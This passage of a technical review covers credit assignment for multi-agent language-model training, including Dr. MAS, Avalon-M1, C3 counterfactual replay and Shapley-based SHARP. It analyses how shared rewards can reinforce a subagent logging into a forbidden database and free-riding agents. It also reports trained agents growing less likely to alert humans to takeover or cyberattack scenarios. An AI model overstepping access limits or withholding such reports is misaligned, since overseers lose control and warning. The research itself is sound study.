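In the example, this factor is (0.25 + 0.0625)/0.1875, or about 1.67. If seven runs succeed with one search each and the eighth fails after seven searches, it rises to 3.6. With separate baselines, the factor is always 1.

A badly placed baseline makes individual updates larger and less reliable. It does not by itself change the average direction of training, because the effect of shifting every possible action's advantage by the same amount cancels out over many samples. But large updates can do lasting damage, since the next batch of runs comes from the altered model.

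Feng and colleagues tested Dr. MAS on mathematics with a solver and a verifier, and on search questions with a verifier, a search agent and an answer agent. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, across six benchmarks for mathematics and seven for search.

| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Team sharing one model: GRPO | Team sharing one model: Dr. MAS | Team with separate models: GRPO | Team with separate models: Dr. MAS |
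|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The 28.0% in the last row reflects a collapse in which the team learned under GRPO to stop calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute the collapse to large gradients, and their ablation supports this. In the same setup, accuracy rose to 39.1% when each agent had its own mean, 42.9% when each had its own standard deviation, and 43.8% when each had both.

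The collapse also inflates the overall result on search. Feng and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.2% across the four team configurations, but without the collapsed one it would be 4.8%, close to the 5.6% on mathematics. Separate baselines therefore seem to bring a modest, fairly consistent gain and protect against an occasional collapse.

*s³* (2026), which also gives every action the team's advantage, normalises once per team instead of using a separate baseline for each agent. It argues that treating teammates as independent samples counts one outcome several times. Dr. MAS does this in the example, where each failed run enters the search agent's average three times. The choice should matter little when the agents act about equally often in each run, because their own averages are then close to the team's.

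### Shared rewards in larger teams

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for a plain shared reward. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as an organisation, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists who communicate through a message board. Every agent's tokens receive the same collective advantage, and the training does not estimate individual contributions. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile, and the trainer penalises teams that hire fewer specialists than they are allowed.

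Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes tests of the model working alone, so it doesn't isolate the improvement in teamwork. After training, the full team beat the single agent on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. The team scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% for the single agent, but did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks. For two other models that had not trained in the same team setup, using it lowered scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, so the gain probably depends on training, not just on having more agents.

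Much of the team's advantage also depends on having more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues let the single agent write as much as the team did, it recovered about four fifths of that advantage. The team reached similar scores in roughly a third of the estimated time.

These results show that a shared reward can train a useful team of nine agents, though Moonshot's reasons for freezing the subagents might suggest otherwise. Xu and colleagues add that a more complicated credit rule may give agents something new to exploit. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison team with individual credit, so we can't tell from their experiment whether such a team would have learned faster or better.

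### Agents that stop contributing

Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists free-riding, in which an agent does little but shares the team's reward, as a recurring failure of trained teams. Older research calls it the lazy-agent problem. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can begin once one agent has a useful policy, because training may then discourage a second agent from trying actions that disrupt the first. As in serial collapse, training penalises the second agent for poor early attempts, even if it would help the team after more training.

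Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured the problem in ReMA, a system for mathematics in which a planning agent gives instructions and a reasoning agent carries them out. To measure a message's influence, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written.

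With a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the two-role ReMA team's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%. A single agent trained with GRPO did better, averaging 55.1%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If two successful runs both have an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run but 1/6 in a six-turn run. An early blank message in the two-turn run is therefore reinforced three times as strongly as a useful message in the six-turn run.

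When both runs fail, the division gives each turn in the shorter run a larger penalty, although they argue that it favours short runs in this case too. The formula should therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems that the team can already solve. WideSeek-R1's averaging over agents has a similar side effect, because the orchestrator's tokens count for less in a successful run with many subagents.

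Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next step. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. The team's average accuracy rose to 58.4%, above the single agent's, and the reasoning agent's influence grew during training. In the ablation, removing any of the three changes lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, though one benchmark has only 30 problems, so a 6.7-point gap there is a difference of two answers. The influence bonus can also reward a persuasive mistake as much as a good idea, since both can sway the next agent. Another approach is to reward each agent for its marginal contribution to the result.

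Agents that share a reward don't always free-ride. In WideSeek-R1, the average subagent took 6.2 turns after training, up from 2.9, and the orchestrator started about twice as many subagents. This is probably because the orchestrator has no search tool and can't do the subagents' work itself. By contrast, ReMA's planner can solve the mathematics alone, and the answer agent in the collapsed search team could reply from memory. If this explanation is right, developers can prevent some free-riding by giving each agent a tool that the others lack.

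### Faulty reports in successful runs

Separate baselines make the shared reward less noisy but don't make it more informative about an agent's work. Suppose the search agent in the Dr. MAS example guesses a date in one of the six successful runs. Dr. MAS gives the guess +1, the same as it gives a careful search in another successful run. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit across agents and turns remains unsolved.

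Xu and colleagues added a filter that applies when the final answer has a valid format. It leaves out of training any subagent that exceeded its limit on turns or context, so a correct answer can't reward that failure. The filter doesn't catch a subagent that stayed within its limits but returned a wrong date.

*From Delegation to Coordination* offers the most direct evidence that shared credit can make subagents' work worse. The researchers first trained a model on example runs, then continued training from that checkpoint in three separate ways. They tested each version on BrowseComp, and an AI judge labelled every subagent report as helpful, neutral or harmful. In their method, LEAD-RL, a helpful report receives the team's advantage only if that advantage is positive, and a harmful report receives it only if it is negative. Neutral reports receive the advantage unchanged.

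| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| All agents, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

With shared credit, the proportion of helpful reports fell by about a fifth, while freezing the subagents left it almost unchanged. The drop would be expected if training rewarded poor reports in successful runs and penalised good ones in failed runs, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause. The agents also took fewer steps, so they may have gathered less evidence.

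The accuracy figures are less conclusive. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and neither shared credit nor frozen subagents clearly beat the other. Both scored below the starting checkpoint, whereas Avalon-M1 improved under a shared reward. Noise is one possible reason for the difference, since Zarov and colleagues compared 16 runs of each task and the LEAD-RL experiments compared only four.

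LEAD-RL's judge checks for useful evidence, so it misses some masked faults. Its instructions classify an unsupported guess as neutral even when the guess is right, and a neutral report in a successful run keeps its full reward. If the Birch subagent takes the correct year from the forbidden database, its report is accurate and has a source, so the judge would probably label it helpful. The subagent would then get no penalty for the login even when the team failed, and each success would train it to log in again. PARL avoids this by freezing the subagent.

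Zarov and colleagues found a change of this kind that their reward did not measure. They placed the model in three simulated scenarios where other agents were doing something dangerous or dishonest. The model almost always refused to take part, both before and after training. But in two of the scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, its agents became less likely to report the problem to a human as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested that explanation.

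## Replaying the run with one message changed (C3)

When a judge labels a subagent's report as helpful or harmful, the label is a guess about how the report affected the team. If the team communicates in text, a trainer can test this directly by going back to the moment before the subagent wrote the report, inserting a different report and letting the rest of the team finish the task again. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues turn this test into a training method called credit assignment by counterfactual continuation (C3).

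Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's May 2026 survey of orchestration traces attach a training signal to individual messages. One uses the outcome of a debate between agents as a reward. C3 is the only one that estimates what would have happened with a different message.

### Four versions of one report

Suppose the Alder and Cedar subagents have correctly reported 1971 and 1968, and the Birch subagent has finished its searches and is about to write its report. This is a decision point, where one agent reads a context and writes one whole message.

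C3 starts from an ordinary run by a copy of the model that stays fixed for that round of training. The trainer saves the trace up to each decision point. It then returns to one of these points and has the same agent write several alternative messages from exactly the same context. After each alternative, the remaining agents finish the run several times, and a program scores every final answer. If alternative $j$ gets $c_j$ continuations with rewards $R_{j,1}, \dots, R_{j,c_j}$, its estimated value is their average:

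$$\hat{Q}_j = \frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{m=1}^{c_j} R_{j,m}.$$

The advantage is the difference between this value and the average for the other alternatives, weighted by their numbers of continuations:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - B_j, \qquad \text{where } B_j = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} c_i\,\hat{Q}_i}{\sum_{i\neq j} c_i}.$$

The baseline $B_j$ excludes the alternative it is compared with, so a good message doesn't raise its own baseline. The difficulty of the question cancels out because all the alternatives start from the same point in the same run.

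Suppose the Birch subagent writes four versions of its report, and the orchestrator finishes the run four times from each:

| Birch subagent's report | Right answers out of 4 | Average reward | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, with a quotation from the annual report | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 1962, with no source | 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| "The early 1960s" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
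| 1982 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The trainer applies each advantage to every token of the message with PPO's update rule. In one continuation from the vague report, the orchestrator guessed the year correctly. A shared reward would normally reinforce the report in that run, but C3 gives it an advantage of −0.33 because other reports based on the same searches did better.

### How much of an advantage is noise

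These advantages rest on only four continuations each. For $n$ alternatives with $c$ continuations each, Chen and colleagues derive the variance that comes from chance in the continuations:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 n}{c\,(n-1)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward among continuations of the same message. For a reward of 0 or 1, it is at most 0.25, which occurs when the team succeeds half the time. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance of an advantage estimate is then 0.25 × 4/(4 × 3) = 0.083, so its standard error is about 0.29. The standard error of the difference between two advantages is 0.47. The quoted report is therefore very likely better than the misread date, but the gap between +0.67 and +0.33 could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error would take 64 continuations in total instead of 16.

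With a fixed total of 16 continuations, the worst-case standard error is 0.25 for two alternatives, 0.29 for four and 0.38 for eight. Two alternatives give the least noise but only one comparison, so the formula alone doesn't determine the best number of alternatives.

The formula contains no term for the number of agents. In six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted value. Agents that act after the decision point can raise $\sigma^2$ through their own random choices, but $\sigma^2$ cannot exceed 0.25 when the reward is 0 or 1. Everything before the decision point is the same for all alternatives, so it adds no noise to the comparison.

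In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise from later choices as well. A language model uses random numbers to pick its tokens, and their method, TWICE, reuses the original run's random numbers after the changed step. If the orchestrator misread the Cedar summary in the original run, it will probably misread it in the changed run too. The mistake then affects both scores equally and doesn't distort the credit for the Birch report. In tests with single search agents, TWICE reduced the share of credit estimates with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. They did not test it on teams.

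### When the trace is the state

A replay is a fair test only if it restores everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues call this condition "the trace is the state". Let $\tau_{<u}$ be the trace before decision point $u$, and let $S_u$ be the complete state of the system there. For every message $a$ that the trainer wants to evaluate, the condition is

$$P(\text{later messages}, R \mid \tau_{<u}, a) = P(\text{later messages}, R \mid S_u, a),$$

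where the trainer inserts $a$ in both cases. If this holds, C3's advantages are unbiased, so their only error is the sampling noise described above. Chen and colleagues call such credit "exact" in this sense. They sort systems into three cases:

- **Recorded.** The trace contains everything that matters to the rest of the run, including tool results, the contents of memory and the choice of which agent acts next, and the trainer restores all of it.
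- **Resampled.** Some component is random, such as a simulated customer, but the trainer can draw its behaviour afresh from the same distribution. The credit stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
- **Hidden state.** Something affects the rest of the run that the trainer has neither recorded nor resampled. C3 then comes with no guarantee.

A live website is an example of hidden state. If a news site corrects an article between two continuations, the difference in their results may come from the correction rather than the changed message. Sites where agents can act add another problem, because if one continuation books the last seat on a flight, the next one can't book it. Surio and colleagues suggest saving web results for the length of a training step. This would keep the article the same in every continuation, but it wouldn't make the booked seat available again.

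Trainers can rebuild some environments by rerunning the agent's commands. This matters for a coding agent because it changes files, and putting the text of the trace back into its context doesn't restore those files. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reran agents' recorded commands in fresh containers, which are isolated copies of the software environment. The commands returned their original success and error codes in 707 of 708 replays. The experiment also shows why a trainer must run new continuations instead of reusing old ones. When a different model took over early in a run, only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the original log matched the new run.

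Even a purely textual replay can differ slightly from the original run. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) continued a model's solution to a maths problem both from the internal state saved when the model wrote the text and from the same text entered as a new prompt. Rounding made the internal numbers slightly different. With the new prompt, 34% of the credit estimates for single tokens changed sign or moved to or from zero, compared with 15% when Matteson repeated the measurement from the saved state. The errors averaged out to about zero, so they should matter less for C3's averages than for a single estimate. They disappeared entirely with software that makes the calculations independent of how the server groups its requests.

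The condition also rules out replaying from many existing logs. Who&When's logs, for example, are too incomplete.

### Ranking plans by replay and by prediction

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on mathematics problems. In their main workflow, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor uses it to write the solution. Both run on Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers kept fixed for this test. At each of 500 decision points, the Reasoner wrote four plans and the Actor wrote four solutions from each plan.

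They used 400 of these points to train a critic that predicts each plan's value, and kept 100 for testing. As a reference, they ran 16 fresh continuations from every test plan. C3's ranking of the plans had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The critic's correlation was 0.29. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, so C3 came close to the best agreement this reference allowed.

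The critic had a harder task because it predicted the values without seeing any continuations of the test plans. It was also a small text encoder, and a larger one might do better. But training it on two and four times as much data did not close the gap.

Replay can show a trainer which of four plans is best, but it is less reliable for showing which step of a run mattered most. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), Haiyue Zhang studied a single agent doing simulated household tasks. At each of 172 steps, Zhang continued the run from the agent's original action and from four alternatives, 16 times each, then repeated the whole experiment. When the steps were ranked by the effect of the original action, the rankings from the two experiments had a correlation of only 0.33. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Agreement was better within individual runs, with a median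 correlation of 0.60 where Zhang could calculate it.

### Why the first message of a long chain gets little credit

Chen and colleagues also measured how consistently C3 ranks four alternatives by splitting each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and correlating the two resulting rankings. The table shows the result for the first message in each workflow. "Signal" is the variance in the alternatives' true values, and "noise" is the variance of an average over four continuations.

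| Workflow | Decision points | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

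The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, while the signal falls by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and nine agents work on it afterwards. Different wordings of the problem hardly affect the final answer, so there is almost no difference between the messages to rank. By the variance formula, C3 would need about 50 times as many continuations to rank these messages as reliably as it ranks the plans in the two-agent chain.

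The number of decision points alone doesn't explain the decline, because two agents taking two turns each have more decision points than the three-agent chain but much higher reliability. The figures cover only the first message in each workflow. Later messages may have a larger effect, particularly the last one, which contains the answer.

### Training a two-agent team

Chen and colleagues compared training with C3 to training with two established multi-agent methods, MAPPO and MAGRPO. MAPPO extends PPO with a central critic, which takes all the agents' contexts as input and predicts the reward at each decision point. MAGRPO extends GRPO by comparing whole runs of the team and giving every agent in a run the same advantage. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes central critics as resource-intensive and unstable for language models, which is the main reason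 to avoid them.

Each method could use eight complete solutions per problem. MAPPO and MAGRPO generated eight separate runs, each with a plan and a solution. C3 generated two plans and four solutions from each plan, then used the same eight solutions to evaluate both the plans and the Actor's work.

Suppose three of the four solutions from plan A are right, but only one of the four from plan B is. Plan A gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan B gets −0.5. C3 compares each solution only with the other three from the same plan. The one right solution from plan B gets 1 − 0 = +1, because the other three failed. The Actor gets strong credit for succeeding with a poor plan, while the Reasoner is still penalised for writing it. A shared reward would reinforce both messages in that run.

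The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, for the two-agent team on Qwen3-4B. The two accuracy columns come from separate training experiments with different limits on message length.

| Method | Accuracy, 512-token limit | Accuracy, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | – | 88.5% | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 191.9 million |
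| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% before training broke down, 1.9% at the end | 213.6 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120.0 million |

With the 512-token limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by an average of 8.28 percentage points over five training runs (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08). It had no clear advantage on two easier sets of problems, where the methods were close to the maximum score, or on an exam with only 30 problems.

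With a limit of 2,048 tokens per message, even the untrained team scored 88.5%, well above C3's score with a limit of 512. Much of C3's lead under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to write solutions that fit. Under the longer limit, C3 led MAGRPO's best reported model by only 0.5 points, with just one trained model per method. C3's lead over MAPPO was larger on AMC23, another competition set, where it scored 81.1% against 78.3%.

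C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO with the longer limit because it reuses plans. It generates two plans and eight solutions per problem, for a total of ten messages. Eight separate runs would generate sixteen, so C3 generates 37.5% fewer messages. In a three-agent team with a Verifier that checks the solution, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and again had the highest accuracy on MATH500.

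These teams are small and have fixed roles, and their agents don't use tools. Chen and colleagues did not train a team whose orchestrator decides how many subagents to start, or one that searches the web.

### The cost in longer runs

The saving depends on sharing continuations between decision points, which becomes difficult in longer chains. If each of ten agents in a chain wrote two alternatives after every version of the preceding message, the tree would end in 1,024 final answers.

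A trainer could instead replay each decision point separately. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, replaying the first of ten agents' decisions would take 4 messages from that agent and 16 × 9 = 144 from the agents after it. Doing this for all ten agents would take 760 messages, compared with 80 for eight ordinary runs. The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, because a longer chain has more messages to replace and more work to repeat after each one. If the 1,500 steps of a large Kimi K2.5 run formed a single chain, crediting every step this way would take about 18 million steps. The total would be lower if some agents worked in parallel, since changing the Alder subagent's report doesn't require the Cedar subagent to search again.

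Spreading a fixed budget of continuations over more decision points doesn't solve the problem. Eight continuations per question are enough for two alternatives at each of four decision points. With five or more, some would have only one alternative and nothing to compare it with.

A trainer could replay only the messages that seem most important. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a predictor that ranks the events in a trace by how useful a replay would be, without running any replays. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang suggests that very long runs might need a model that predicts the results of the replays. Predicting the results would save compute, but this kind of prediction ranked plans much less accurately than C3.

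C3 also replaces whole messages, so it can't isolate the effect of one part of a long plan. Some methods for training orchestrators instead change one field of a plan at a time.

### Faults that other agents repair

Suppose the orchestrator always checks Birch's date in the annual report before answering. All four versions of the Birch subagent's report then lead to the right answer every time, so all four advantages are zero. These advantages correctly reflect the reports' effect on the answer. But training then does nothing to stop the subagent from writing 1982, so the orchestrator has to keep correcting it.

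C3 can detect a fault that other agents repair only some of the time. In a majority vote among three subagents, each right 80% of the time, the third report can't change the result if the first two have both reported 1962, so its advantage is zero. If the first two disagree, the third report decides the answer. They disagree in 32% of runs, which explains the average effect of 0.32. A shared reward gives the same average effect, but C3 doesn't have to separate the third report's effect from the random variation in the first two.

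Conversely, a message with a mistake can deserve positive credit. In *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), five solvers send proposals to an integrator, which writes the final answer. On one problem about rolling metal, all five proposed answers were wrong. One message contained a formula that gives the correct thickness, 7.00 mm, but its stated answer was 1.73 mm. With all five messages, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 attempts. Without the message containing the formula, it was right in none of 20. When Yang and colleagues removed a different wrong message instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20.

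They picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held in a larger test. Of 73 messages with wrong answers that had seemed helpful, 34 helped again in fresh runs. Chance alone would be expected to account for at most 21. C3 could reward such a message for doing better than the alternatives. Because every token in the message gets the same advantage, training would then reinforce the arithmetic mistake along with the formula.

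C3 can also reinforce a rule violation. Suppose one of the Birch subagent's four alternatives is to log into the forbidden database, which leads to the right answer in all four continuations. The other three alternatives are permitted searches, each of which leads to the right answer in three of its four continuations. C3 gives the login an advantage of +0.25 and each permitted search about −0.08. If a program detects the login and sets the reward for those runs to 0, the login gets −0.75 and each permitted search gets +0.25. C3 can therefore direct the penalty at the message that broke the rule, but only if the reward includes a check for the violation.

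## Dividing the reward among agents by Shapley value (SHARP)

C3 compares a message with other messages that the same agent could have written. An older approach compares the team's result with the result it would have reached without that agent. Let $N$ be the set of agents in the team, and let $v(S)$ be the reward that a subset $S$ of them would earn. Agent $i$ then gets

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

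Researchers call this a difference reward. In Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 version, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the trainer replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of deleting it. Ben-Gal and Tong's contribution signal, which was much less noisy in large teams than a shared reward, is the same kind of reward.

### When two agents find the same fact

Suppose agents A and B each find the year Birch opened its first foreign factory, and agent C uses it to calculate how long Birch had been operating abroad by 2000. The team succeeds if C gets the year from either A or B. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the result, because the other still supplies the year. Difference rewards therefore give C the full reward and give A and B nothing. If training then let both A and B get worse at searching, the team would fail.

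The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. Each agent gets the average amount that its arrival adds to the reward.

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival makes the team succeed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

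C gets 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. In general,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before $i$. The shares always add up to the team's reward, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero.

The same reasoning applies to votes. If three subagents all report the right year and the majority decides, removing any one does not change the answer, so each gets a difference reward of zero. The Shapley value gives each 1/3. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on committees, going back to Shapley and Shubik in 1954, that measures how often a member is decisive rather than whether it is present.

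Now suppose A misreads the year as 1982 and C uses B's correct date. The team needs only B and C, which get 1/2 each, and A gets zero. A isn't penalized for the error, but it loses the 1/6 it would have earned with the right year. If C instead chose between the two dates at random, the full team would be right half the time and A's share would be −1/6. So A's credit becomes negative only if the team sometimes fails to correct its mistake. If A takes the right year from a forbidden database, it gets the same 1/6 as for an honest search.

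The main drawback is the computation needed to evaluate every subset of agents. Three agents form 8 subsets, ten form 1,024, and a hundred form about 10³⁰. A trainer can sample random orders instead, but small shares are hard to measure. In a successful team of 100 equally useful agents, where extra agents never do harm, each agent is decisive in 1% of orders. The typical error would shrink to the size of one agent's share after about 100 sampled orders, or around 10,000 partial runs per question. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang calls Shapley sampling intractable for teams of the size companies now use.

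### How SHARP assigns credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), by researchers at the ride-hailing company Didi and several universities, introduced a cheaper method called SHARP. One model plays both a planner, which splits up the question, and the workers that carry out the parts. After a run, the trainer masks one worker's output, has the planner answer without it, and computes

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

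where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run without worker $m$. In one example, a worker finds that 92% of the world's Jews in 1931 were Ashkenazi. With that report masked, the planner guesses 85%, so the worker's credit is +1.

Despite its name, SHARP uses a difference reward rather than an average over orders of joining, so it would give A and B nothing in the example above. The published formula removes only one worker at a time, although Zhang's survey of credit-assignment methods describes SHARP as sampling coalitions.

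SHARP adds this credit to the shared reward for the final answer and to a score for valid tool calls, with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If all of a worker's tool calls are valid and each scores 1, its total reward is:

| Result of the run | Result without the worker | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.8 |

A worker whose mistake the team corrected gets 1.0, the same as a worker whose correct report was unnecessary. Like Dr. MAS, SHARP then gives each agent its own baseline.

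The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. If the planner starts only A and C, both are necessary and the average is 1. If it also starts B as a check on A, the average drops to 1/3 when both searches succeed. This discourages wasteful duplication, but also backups that would protect the team from a bad search.

### SHARP's results

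The researchers trained SHARP on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three research benchmarks that it had not trained on. All the systems in this table use Qwen3-8B:

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2% | 27.5% | 7.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
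| One agent, GRPO | 45.9% | 28.0% | 7.5% | 30.2% | 27.9% |
| Planner and workers, shared reward (MATPO) | 47.0% | 31.7% | 7.5% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| SHARP | 50.8% | 33.7% | 8.5% | 37.3% | 32.6% |

The abstract reports average relative gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams, each measured against the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. The comparison with MATPO is more informative about credit assignment, and it shows an average gain of 1.75 percentage points.

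In the ablation on MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% without the removal-based credit, 47.6% when only the planner received it, 48.0% when only the workers did, and 50.8% when both did. The researchers conclude that the planner's credit and the workers' credit reinforce each other. But with 200 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and the 0.6-point gain from crediting only the planner is about one question.

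Removing a worker usually didn't change the result. After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, compared with 11.0% and 5.5% before. The remaining 83% had zero credit. The researchers suggest that much of what these workers did was redundant or neutral. But a worker can also get zero credit because a teammate found the same fact, or because the run failed for more than one reason, and SHARP's formula can't distinguish these cases.

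Negative credit can be misleading too. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet. With the report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark counted as correct. SHARP classed the accurate report as harmful because the credit it assigns depends on the same reference answer as the shared reward.

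The extra runs roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team then used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. The analysis of training time and token use does not include a shared-reward team trained for twice as long, which would show whether the extra computing time helps more when used to assign credit or to do more ordinary runs.

### A Thinker and a Solver

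*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for a pair of agents that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. For each problem, the trainer runs the pair four times and the Solver alone four times. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the Solver's solo reward, so the Thinker gets no credit for a problem that the Solver would have solved anyway.

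The trainer can't remove the Solver, because then there would be no answer, so the Solver's reward is a mixture of the pair's score and its solo score. The pair's score gets more weight if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction doesn't bias the Thinker's gradient, because the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. They also give a condition under which the subtraction reduces noise compared with a reward that has no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, and subtracting the solo score as well can add noise.

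Suppose the pair solves a problem in all four runs and the Solver alone solves it in three of four. With a shared reward, GRPO gives all four Thinker messages an advantage of zero. Subtracting each run's solo score gives the message paired with the failed solo attempt an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, although the message had nothing to do with that failure. Averaging the four solo scores first would remove this noise, but the trainer would then subtract the same number from every run. GRPO's own baseline would cancel that number, so the Thinker would get the same advantages as with the shared reward. Any benefit may therefore come from the Solver's reward, or from giving some problems more weight than others.

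The results are mixed. With GRPO, the method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 for all four models tested. On AMC23, a much smaller set, the difference ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With the GSPO optimiser, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 using the method and 87.0% using the shared reward. Li and colleagues trained each version once and did not match compute between versions. Removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver made some use of the Thinker's reasoning.

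### What deletion does to the later agents

Chen and colleagues object that deleting an agent's message changes what every later agent reads. An orchestrator that normally receives three reports may behave oddly when one is blank. The comparison then measures the value of having the agent on the team rather than the value of its message.

In the C3 example, the four versions of the Birch report led to average rewards of 1.00, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the orchestrator guesses right a quarter of the time with no report, the removal-based credits are 0.75, 0.50, 0 and −0.25. Measured against the four reports' average reward of 0.50, the credits would be 0.50, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.50. Removal therefore raises every credit by 0.25, and extra runs would make the estimate of that shift more precise without reducing it.

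Chen and colleagues prove that the shift can't be larger than how much deletion changes the distribution of what a later agent reads, multiplied by how much the expected reward varies with what it reads. To measure the shift in practice, they deleted the opening message of a three-agent maths team on 150 problems. The shifts went in both directions and had an average size of about 0.16, where a right answer is worth 1, though part of this is sampling noise. Replacing the message with a neutral placeholder instead of a blank made no detectable difference.

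Removing a message also shortens the next agent's prompt, so in *Wrong but Useful*, Yang and colleagues checked whether prompt length could explain the effect of removing single messages. The benefit of some wrong messages remained after these checks.

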